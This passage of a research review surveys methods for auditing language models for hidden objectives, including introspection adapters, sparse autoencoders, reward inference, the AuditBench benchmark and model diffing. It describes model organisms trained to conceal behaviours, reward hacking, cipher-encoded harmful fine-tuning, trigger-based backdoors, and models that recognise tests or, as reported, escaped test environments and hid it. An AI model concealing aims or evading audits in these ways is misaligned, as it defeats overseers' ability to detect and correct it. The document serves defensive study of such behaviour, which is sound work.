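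These experiments were small and preliminary, and a model that describes its habit correctly may not always be reporting it. One model had learned to structure its explanations as circular journeys. With the spy vector applied, it described its conversations as journeys that come full circle, but this answer demonstrates the habit at least as much as it reports it. Even so, the results weaken the case that the adapter has a special ability to inspect the model. Part of the adapter's effect may come from shifting the model away from its usual assistant role.

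### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues concede that the adapter has a high false positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter still tends to report some of them, especially on the original base model. This is not surprising, since every model in the training set had a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

The choice of models used to train the adapter also affects the reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included 100 models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. They suspect that the harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, a report depends on the adapter's training as well as the audited model, and the auditor can't separate the two influences by reading it. They say they can't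 yet give principled advice on what to include in the training set.

The forum study also found that a model with the adapter gave far fewer correct reports when the experimenters began its reply with a few misleading words and let it continue. Even a neutral opening led the base model to give a false report, with or without the adapter, so the adapter neither causes nor removes this weakness. In an audit, the auditor writes the questions and any openings, so the main danger is that an auditor with a theory will unintentionally lead the model to confirm it.

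The firm can check a report by testing the chatbot, as it can with a LoRAcle's answers. It can also ask the adapter about a particular suspicion. When Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, the adapter was right more than 90 percent of the time about whether a model had a named behaviour. Behaviours that appear only with a trigger are more difficult. If the adapter reports the behaviour but leaves out the trigger, as it did with the ciphers, ordinary testing may not produce the behaviour, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the report is false.

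The researchers acknowledge that the method is also limited by the compute it needs, since an auditor has to fine-tune hundreds of models for each base model. After that, checking another model takes little compute, as with meta-classifiers.

### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders can

The argument for self-description assumes that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer can't, which researchers call *privileged access*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists privileged access among the core hypotheses of research into how networks work internally. A common test is to train two models on the same facts about one of them, then ask both new questions about that model. If that model answers better than the other, it must be using information that the shared facts didn't contain.

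Results conflict on whether models can be trained to explain themselves better than other models can explain them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that they can on all three kinds of question it covers, even when the other models are more capable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no such advantage. In that experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model judged claims about the other as well as the other did itself.

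The results may differ because the experiments used different kinds of questions. The experiments that favour self-explanation used questions about a model's internals, such as what happens to its output when someone changes its activations. The other experiment used questions about outward behaviour, which an outsider can learn from examples. A hidden objective falls between the two, because it concerns behaviour but the available examples don't show it. None of these experiments shows whether an introspection adapter should beat a LoRAcle, which has access to the same weight difference. To find out, researchers would have to train both on the same fine-tuned models.

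Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that apparent self-knowledge can come from clues in the prompt. In one earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well. This objection is weak against DIT because every model gets the same question, "What topic were you trained on?" The question contains no clue to the topic, so a correct answer has to come from the weights.

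Singh and colleagues also hold that real introspection requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, not merely use them. No experiment shows that introspection adapters achieve this. In their ICML abstract, Shenoy and colleagues describe the result as "faithful introspection", but their full paper does not claim introspection in the strict sense. An auditor doesn't need strict introspection. If the chatbot names the preferred brand because the adapter makes it start to act on the preference, the firm still learns the brand.

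It matters more whether a report depends on the part of the model it is supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that ordinary supervised training can teach a model to produce self-reports that bypass the relevant internal state. Interventions during training reduced the problem. Introspection adapters start with ordinary supervised training, so they may have the same fault. This may explain why, for two models that hide their abilities, the adapter described passwords and question categories like those in its own training set instead of the real ones.

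### Whether this is an external tool

DIT and introspection adapters are not external in the strict sense, because the audited model generates the report. Goel and colleagues point out that the arithmetic permits another description. Weight changes add up in any order, so

(M + A) + Δ = (M + Δ) + A.

An auditor can build an interpreter, M + A, from a base model M and an adapter A that they trust, and give it the suspect weight difference Δ as input. They can also attach A to the suspect model, M + Δ, and ask it to describe itself. Both approaches produce the same network, M + A + Δ.

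DIT and a LoRAcle differ in what the suspect weights can do. A LoRAcle receives them as directions in its prompt, and its own weights interpret them and write the answer. In DIT, the suspect weights help process the question and choose every word of the reply, so a contractor who trains those weights directly influences the report. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter could also interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

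Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got models to report behaviours they had been trained to conceal, so ordinary concealment training doesn't remove the information. But that training taught the models to conceal the behaviours when questioned, not to resist this adapter. A report of a brand preference is therefore more useful to the firm than a report of none, because the firm can test the chatbot for that preference. If the adapter reports no preference, the chatbot may not have one, or the contractor may have trained it not to reveal one.

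## The case for investigating behaviour and training data instead

The firm still has to test the chatbot to learn whether the output of a LoRAcle or an introspection adapter is true. Supporters of behavioural investigation would start with the testing. They argue that an objective matters because of what the model does in pursuit of it, and that a person who notices something odd can form a hypothesis, test it, and try another if it fails. Nobody has to list the possible secrets in advance. If the chatbot mentions one brand of kettle suspiciously often, the firm can ask it about toasters, put the same questions to the base model, and search the training data for the brand name.

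Investigating behaviour and training data only works if the investigator comes across a clue. Someone who never enters the trigger phrase will not see its effect, and a model can give an innocent explanation for a habit. In 2025, Anthropic used the model that adds chocolate to recipes to test whether researchers could find a hidden objective despite these obstacles.

### A model with a known aim

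Experimenters can grade an audit only if they know the right answer, including the aim behind the model's habits. Here they had good grounds for naming that aim as a high score from reward models, because the model also exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit. Invented blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts described the 52 errors to the model, but it did not exploit them until Anthropic rewarded it for doing so. The concealment training worked partly by teaching the model that reward models penalize any admission of its reasons.

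### The blind auditing game

The researchers who trained the model kept their work secret from four auditing teams. All four teams received the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. The teams first investigated freely. Anthropic then told them about one of the 52 habits and asked for its root cause and a list of the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the habits to errors in reward models and list those errors.

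The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and please. They also wrote the opening of its reply as private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued these notes by mentioning reward models.

Three teams gave the correct answer, each after finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The team without the data failed. Once a team had found those documents, it could read the errors listed there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes.

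This is evidence that people can find an aim without a set of labels, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. There were only four teams, and they differed in their access to the model, so the missing data may not fully explain why one team failed. The data were unusually helpful because they contained documents that stated the secret outright. A model that learned its aim through reinforcement learning alone might have no such documents in its training data. The contractor's dataset probably wouldn't contain a memo about the preferred brand either, though it might contain many recommendations of it.

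### Sparse autoencoders

The 90-minute success relied on a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for breaking activations into parts that people can interpret. A single unit in a network rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

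Here b is a fixed starting point, and the strengths fᵢ are zero for nearly all directions. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while allowing only a few non-zero strengths. Suppose b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals three times the first direction plus four times the second, or five times the third. The sparse description uses only the third direction.

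Each direction, together with its strength, is called a *feature*. The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers work out what each one means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this interpretation can be difficult and that a dictionary may have no feature for the concept an auditor needs.

The winning researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that the sentence activated. One of them was most active on training documents about errors in reward models. Anthropic's researchers at first thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then noticed that the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, which could explain the match more simply. To test this, they used the same sentence in a semantic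 search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning without using the audited model, and the search found the documents just as well.

In a second test, the researchers searched the data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate and found only other recipes. With the autoencoder, they found that some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate. An auditor who has only noticed an odd habit could use this method to trace it to its source. However, the autoencoder's own training included the documents about the errors, an advantage that an outside auditor might lack.

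### Answers from outside the assistant role

After the game, Anthropic studied eight auditing techniques more systematically, this time with researchers who knew the model's hidden objective. One group of techniques uses a language model's ability to write in different roles. The training that taught the model to conceal its objective covered only text it wrote as the assistant.

The researchers asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and 1.2 percent of the samples revealed information about the errors. When they asked it to continue a third-person account of an assistant with strange habits, the rate rose to 11.4 percent. These rates are low, but an auditor can collect thousands of samples and needs only one good clue. Recognising that clue among the wrong explanations is harder than obtaining it.

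These techniques may have succeeded partly because of how the researchers made the model. With no prompt, it produced information about the errors in 2.4 percent of samples. The researchers attribute this to training the model on invented documents at a late stage, and expect the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been in its original training.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They used Claude to write conversations designed to extract a confession, then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed its aim. Afterwards, both role-based techniques revealed almost nothing, although the training had not targeted them. With 100 samples per technique, this result is convincing only for the third-person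 account, because a technique that works 1.2 percent of the time would fail on all 100 about 30 percent of the time.

The public model's internal activations still contained evidence of its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that had never been trained on the documents about the errors. One feature was active on those documents and also when the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. A feature shared by such different habits suggests a common cause. But in ordinary text it responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have dismissed it. The researchers did not run a blind game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

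The training data isn't always essential either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' investigator agents found the root cause in Anthropic's original model without it.

### Auditing agents for fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is in a better position than most auditors, because it has the customer's data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. But it can't assign four teams to every fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate each job and score its risk from 0 to 10.

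The researchers tested this agent on eight models that they had tuned with known attacks and five tuned for harmless purposes. In each attack dataset, every example looked harmless on its own. The agent could read single examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, write code, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could adapt that test to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger phrase to each request. The researchers repeated every audit 20 times with each set of tools.

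| Tools | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Reading training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Reading, questioning and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of these, plus the summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.81 |

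When the agent questioned the models without seeing the training data, it did hardly better than guessing. Most of the attacks appear only in response to the right kind of prompt, and the agent needed the data to work out what to send. In one attack, the harmful examples were in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from three examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the tuned one answered in cipher, and the agent decoded the answer. Another attack hid the message in the last word of each line of a poem, and the agent sometimes solved that too. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, which works without the data, got such models to report that they no longer refuse requests, but never to mention the cipher.

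The headline detection rate of 56.2 percent is fragile. There were 160 audits of attack models and 100 of harmless models for each set of tools, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent means one false alarm. With all the tools, allowing no false alarms cuts the detection rate to 6.2 percent. The 100 harmless audits also cover only five different models, too few to estimate how often the agent would wrongly flag a typical customer.

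Combining several audits helped more than adding tools. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit a model separately, then gave their reports to another agent, which could investigate further before assigning the final score. Using only training examples and questions, this arrangement detected 49.4 percent of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent.

Some false alarms were arguably correct. A model tuned on Kashmiri texts sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though nobody had intended this. The researchers' labels were based on the customer's intent, while the agent was judging the resulting model. For a company deciding whether to release a model, how it turned out may matter more than what the customer intended.

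The agent found each attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, in which a reader would find almost nothing suspicious. Its instructions also concerned safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, so it would probably give a low score to a harmless-looking preference for one brand unless the firm changed the instructions.

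### Inferring the reward from a model's answers

An auditor without the training data can try to infer a reward that would explain the model's answers. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inferred reward is a function that scores any answer, including answers the auditor has not yet collected.

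Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied this to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts. In each pair, a non-toxic text o⁺ represented the trained model and a toxic text o⁻ represented the model before training. Their reconstructed reward R̂ is a weighted sum of the activations a text produces. If x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻), the penalty is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, which doubles the weight on pairs that R̂ ranks the wrong way round.

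The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 and 89 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also used them to train new models. For the smaller model, this reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, close to the 6.7 percent achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, the recovered and original rewards also gave similar results, but the original had made little difference.

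This shows that a reward can be reconstructed when the auditor already knows roughly what it is. Joselowitz and colleagues first sorted their texts by toxicity, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know what to sort by. They also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Eight versions of the reward from a single run classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. This variety is mostly a problem for an auditor who wants to know the actual objective, though the researchers consider it useful because it shows several possible interpretations.

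Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a tuned model's answers with its base model's without first sorting them by a known property. Their method assumes that tuning raises the probability of an answer y to a prompt x according to its reward R:

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here β measures how strongly the training kept the model close to its base, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

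R(x, y)/β = log [P_tuned(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + log Z(x).

Suppose a customer asks for a kettle. The base model recommends the contractor's preferred brand with probability 0.10, and the tuned model does so with probability 0.30, which gives a log ratio of 1.10. The combined probability of all other answers falls from 0.90 to 0.70, which gives a log ratio of −0.25. The term log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract, and tuning has favoured the brand by a reward of 1.35β.

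Calculating Z(x) would require adding up every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by mixing one answer from the tuned model with K answers from the base model and training a network to pick out the first. If the tuned model wrote answer i, the probability of the whole set is

P_tuned(yᵢ) · ∏_{j≠i} P_base(yⱼ) = [∏ⱼ P_base(yⱼ)] · e^(R(yᵢ)) / Z,

with the reward now in units of β. The product in brackets and Z are the same whichever answer came from the tuned model, so they cancel. The chance that it was answer i is therefore

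e^(R(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(R(yⱼ)),

and a network that learns to estimate this chance has learned the reward, except for a part that depends only on the prompt.

The paper reports that the reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in tests on known flaws, such as a reward for long answers. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the reconstructed reward into features, and flagged those that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of exploitation. They report more than 90 percent precision in detecting exploitative outputs. Flagging the features requires examples of the flaw, so the auditor again has to suspect it beforehand.

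Many rewards can fit the same answers, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. The method starts by treating all features of the text as equally important, then updates with each pair of answers. A wide distribution means the evidence still fits many objectives. The auditor can add more pairs and check whether it narrows, or insert an irrelevant keyword and check whether the reward model becomes less certain, as it should. A narrow distribution can still be wrong, because it covers only weighted sums of the features the auditor chose. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the pairs that a reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It reports better results than earlier methods on models trained to avoid toxic language.

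None of these refinements is enough to identify a model's aim from its habits. If an auditor collected answers from Anthropic's model, a reward for chocolate, film recommendations and needless decimals would fit them as well as a reward for pleasing reward models. The two rewards predict different behaviour only when the model learns of a new error in reward models, and the auditor has to think of testing that. If a model preferred a brand only when the prompt contained a trigger, the preference would not affect the reconstructed reward unless some of the auditor's prompts contained that trigger.

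### A small judge trained on one kind of fault

An auditor with a particular suspicion can train a classifier on text instead of on networks. A small 2026 experiment tested this approach on a known effect: tuning a model to write insecure code can also worsen its advice on unrelated subjects. The experimenter tuned one copy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 5,000 examples of insecure code and another on 5,000 examples of secure code. The experimenter then used remaining examples from the same dataset to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as a judge, with insecure code scored at 100 and secure code at 0.

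The judge then scored the two models' answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy. Although the judge was trained only on code, it gave higher scores to answers from the model tuned on insecure code. The difference was statistically significant but small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model given only a prompt, could not distinguish the two sets of answers, which differed only slightly, for instance in how they described a risk.

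On programming tasks, the judge preferred the secure model's answer in about 66 percent of pairs, and Sonnet did so in 64 percent. The judge missed a type of security flaw that wasn't in its training examples, but Sonnet caught it. An earlier judge seemed to work well until the experimenter compared its scores with those for a harmlessly tuned model. It had learned to recognise fine-tuning of any kind. Paul's comparison of healthy and DPO adapters can't rule out the same error.

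A judge like this can cost as little as 1/3,000 of what Sonnet costs to run and needs only the model's answers, so it could screen many conversations for one suspected fault. However, the experiment covered only one fault in one model. The judge's training data also came from the same source as the audited model's, so the judge may have recognised that source as well as the fault.

### How Anthropic audits models before release

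Methods from the blind game have since informed audits of commercial models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, combines tests of dangerous abilities with a broad alignment assessment. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, describes a behavioural audit of 2,300 sessions scored on about 30 measures, together with an analysis of the model's internals. Earlier versions of the model had escaped from restricted test environments and covered up what they had done, but the final version did this much less.

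Trained readers have a supporting role in these audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, mainly to find things the models had not put into words. For Mythos Preview, the autoencoders' descriptions pointed to unspoken reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work. For Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. This matters for behavioural audits because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

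Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. As with the Russian replies, the autoencoders helped the researchers decide what to investigate, and they based their conclusions on further evidence.

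*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that a later Anthropic card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. It objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down, that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that most of the evaluators come from the same model family and may share its assumptions. Reading activations could help with the first two problems but less with the third, because both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under audit.

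## Which methods find hidden behaviours in direct comparisons

So far, researchers have designed a separate test for nearly every method. Paul scored his classifier on adapters he had made, Goel and colleagues did the same with DIT, and Anthropic's four teams investigated a single model. A firm choosing between these methods needs to know how well they perform on the same models under the same definition of success. AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms from Sheshadri and colleagues, comes closest to providing that comparison.

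### The AuditBench test

Each of the 14 hidden behaviours appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all of which play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third inserts encoded messages about AI welfare into its output when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

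The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. The *transcript-trained* models were trained on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The *document-trained* models were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. A contractor would be more likely to tune a chatbot on sample conversations than on documents about it, so the transcript-trained models match the firm's problem more closely.

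The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another language model rewrote those replies so that they revealed nothing. The researchers trained half of the models on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. KTO is more effective than supervised fine-tuning.

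The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one of the ten is right. Each tool's average covers 896 runs, 16 for each audited model.

This scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses. Every model in the set also has a hidden behaviour, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. If a tool made the agent always find one behaviour it had never found before, the average would rise by 7.1 points, so a gap of a few points between two tools may reflect a difference on only one or two behaviours.

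### Scores with each tool

The agent can always talk to the model and add to the model's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In most configurations it also gets one extra tool. Three of the possible tools make the model write outside its usual role. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's message, and in *text completion* it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of the three also has a *scaffolded* form, in which a second language model generates 20 or 100 different inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

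Another tool gives the agent reports from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tried 106 standard scenarios on each model. The white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of *steering*. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations to make it more honest or more inclined to confess.

| Test | Tool | Score | What the score counts |
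|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, first results | Conversation alone | about 37% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, first results | Best scaffolded tools | over 50% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | Conversation alone | 35.5% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
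| AuditBench, revised | Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | The same three, unscaffolded | 34.5 to 35.0% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | Petri reports | 30.9% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| AuditBench, revised | Honesty steering | 22.3% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
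| Shenoy and colleagues | Introspection adapter | 59% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Next best method | 53% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Best white-box method | 44% | Runs with a right guess among ten |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Introspection adapter, no agent | 50 of 56 | Models with at least one right report |

In their first results, summarised in a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues found that activation oracles were the best white-box tool. They later found a mistake in the KTO training data. On average, about 11 percent of the pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so some models had learned to end their replies by inventing the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

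The correction weakens the case for introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next best method, but the best tool in the corrected experiments scores 58.0, so they probably ran their comparison on the earlier models. On the corrected models, the adapter's six-point lead could shrink to one point or disappear, though its own score might change too. Until someone repeats the comparison, there is little reason to rank either method above the other. Scaffolded prompting is much cheaper to set up because it doesn't require hundreds of fine-tuned models, but it does require control over the exact text the model receives. The firm has that control because it holds the file.

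The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, but in only 22.2 percent on transcript-trained models with KTO. Scaffolded text completion scored 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups of document-trained models, so its overall average of 58.0 percent implies a score of only about 31 percent on the transcript-trained ones. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with conversation alone, and none improved its score by more than 2.1 points. If the contractor trained the chatbot on conversations and took care to conceal the result, none of these tools would have helped the firm much.

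White-box tools followed the same pattern. They raised the agent's average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

Some tools still made a large difference for particular behaviours. With conversation alone, the agent noticed a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance raised that to eight, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15, so the agent didn't need access to the model's internals. No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried different employers and found the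 favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on one transcript-trained version.

Better training might also improve introspection adapters. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained in the usual way soon memorises its training models. Their remedy is to create extra ones by averaging the weights of two existing models,

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

with λ between 0 and 1, and to train the adapter to report both behaviours. This costs no further fine-tuning of the models themselves. On AuditBench, it raised the share of answers that describe the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points. That share is a stricter measure than the agent's success rate, so nobody can add the 4.7 points to the 59 percent in the table.

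### Comparing the model with a reference

An auditor who has the base model can try to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tested two ways to do this on AuditBench.

The first is *singular-value truncation*. It splits each matrix of the weight difference into its simple pieces, as Paul did, and keeps only the strongest:

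ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … becomes σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

The auditor adds this reduced change to the base model and questions the result. How much of the change survives depends on the stable rank, since the first piece's share of the total squared strength is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = 1 / stable rank.

For the earlier example with singular values (4, 1, 1), the stable rank is 1.125 and the first piece has 89 percent of the squared strength. The experimenters examined an AuditBench adapter in which most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the first piece usually had at least half of the squared strength. They guessed that this piece holds the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones hold the training against confession. If they are right, truncation would remove the training against confession and leave the hidden behaviour.

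In a forum write-up of the method, the experimenters asked each truncated model 15 questions and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. GPT-5 succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of document-trained models but only 18 to 38 percent of transcript-trained ones. Its success rate on document-trained models is far above what the AuditBench agent achieved with most tools. However, GPT-5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 being better at guessing.

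The figures for transcript-trained models may be low because these models seldom confessed even before the concealment training, whereas document-trained models confessed about half the time. Removing the concealment can at best restore a model's original confession rate.

AuditBench may also suit truncation unusually well. The researchers trained the behaviour into one adapter, froze it, trained the concealment into a second, and added the two together. Training both at once might produce a change that is harder to separate. Each model also has only one hidden behaviour. In a test of truncation on a model that seeks high reward-model scores and has 52 odd behaviours, keeping one piece revealed none of them. Keeping two or three pieces revealed three behaviours, and GPT-5 suggested reward models as the cause only when three pieces were kept.

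The second method, *adversarial decoding*, works on the model's next-token probabilities instead of its weights. A hidden behaviour may make certain words more likely without making them likely enough to appear in ordinary answers. The method exaggerates the difference from a reference model until such words come out. A simple rule of this kind scores each possible next token by

log P_tuned + α · log (P_tuned / P_reference),

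where α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the tuned model gives the word "Anthropic" a probability of 0.004 and the reference gives it 0.0001, while both give "the" 0.30. Ordinary sampling would produce "Anthropic" about four times in a thousand. With α = 2, the score for "Anthropic" is log 0.004 + 2 log 40 = 1.86, and the score for "the" is log 0.30 = −1.20, so "Anthropic" now wins.

Naphade and colleagues report that adversarial decoding performs as well as truncation. It also works without the base model if the auditor uses a reference with a safety prompt. They call it a black-box method, but it needs the model's token probabilities, which an auditor with only a chat window doesn't have.

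In 2026, another group used a reference model to pick out revealing text after the tuned model had generated it. They had the tuned model continue about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text, then measured how probable each continuation was under the tuned model and under the reference. Continuations that were probable under one and improbable under the other often revealed the hidden behaviour. When they gave the top-ranked continuations to an AuditBench agent, its average success rate was 73 percent, higher than any agent score in the table. Using an unrelated model from another family as the reference worked almost as well as using the true base model, which would help a firm whose contractor refused to name the base model.

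### Whether LoRAcles have the best score

The abstract of *LoRAcles* claims the best performance on AuditBench but gives no figure. The developer's model cards give figures, but these measure something different from the agent's success rate.

For one version, ceselder used three prompts about each of the 56 models and generated two answers to each prompt. At least one of the six answers was right for 27 models (48.2 percent), but only 13.1 percent of individual answers were right. The rate per model can be much higher than the rate per answer because each model gets six attempts. If each answer independently had a 13.1 percent chance of being right, at least one of six would be right 57 percent of the time.

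Counting any match among the LoRAcle's six guesses is not unfair in itself, since the AuditBench agent also gets several. But the agent can talk to the model and discard guesses that fail, while the LoRAcle works from the weights alone. The LoRAcle was also tested on versions of Qwen3-14B, whereas the scores in the table come from Llama 3.3 70B. A fair comparison would give the LoRAcle's answers to the same agent on the same models, and the LoRAcle might well score above 48.2 percent there.

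The 48.2 percent may also be too high, because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench itself. A second test on the same card, with the same number of directions per matrix, gave 35.7 percent. The behaviour descriptions used for scoring matter even more. The card uses AuditBench's official ones, and ceselder warns that looser descriptions can inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 or more. Even a factor of 1.3 would raise 48.2 percent to about 63, which is higher than any agent score in the table. Anyone comparing a LoRAcle with another tool therefore needs to know which descriptions the judge used.

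The card also reports that the LoRAcle found the behaviour in five of the 56 models with only the strongest direction from each matrix. Truncation also keeps only the strongest piece, but it did much better on document-trained models, perhaps because the truncated model can still run and answer questions about itself.

### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To detect it, they ran two tests of each tool without the agent. In one, they gave all of the tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, they told another model the hidden behaviour and asked how much of the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests left the agent's success rate unchanged or lowered it.

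The agent often neglects a useful tool or uses it badly. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and with prefilling it often wrote openings the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolded tools exploit the same weaknesses in the model as the plain ones, but they help much more because the agent no longer has to think of the inputs.

Noise is another cause. A model steered towards honesty often confesses to faults it doesn't have, and the agent wastes effort on them. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read the reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Petri did help the agent identify the model that defers to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But for the model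 that cares strongly about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37.

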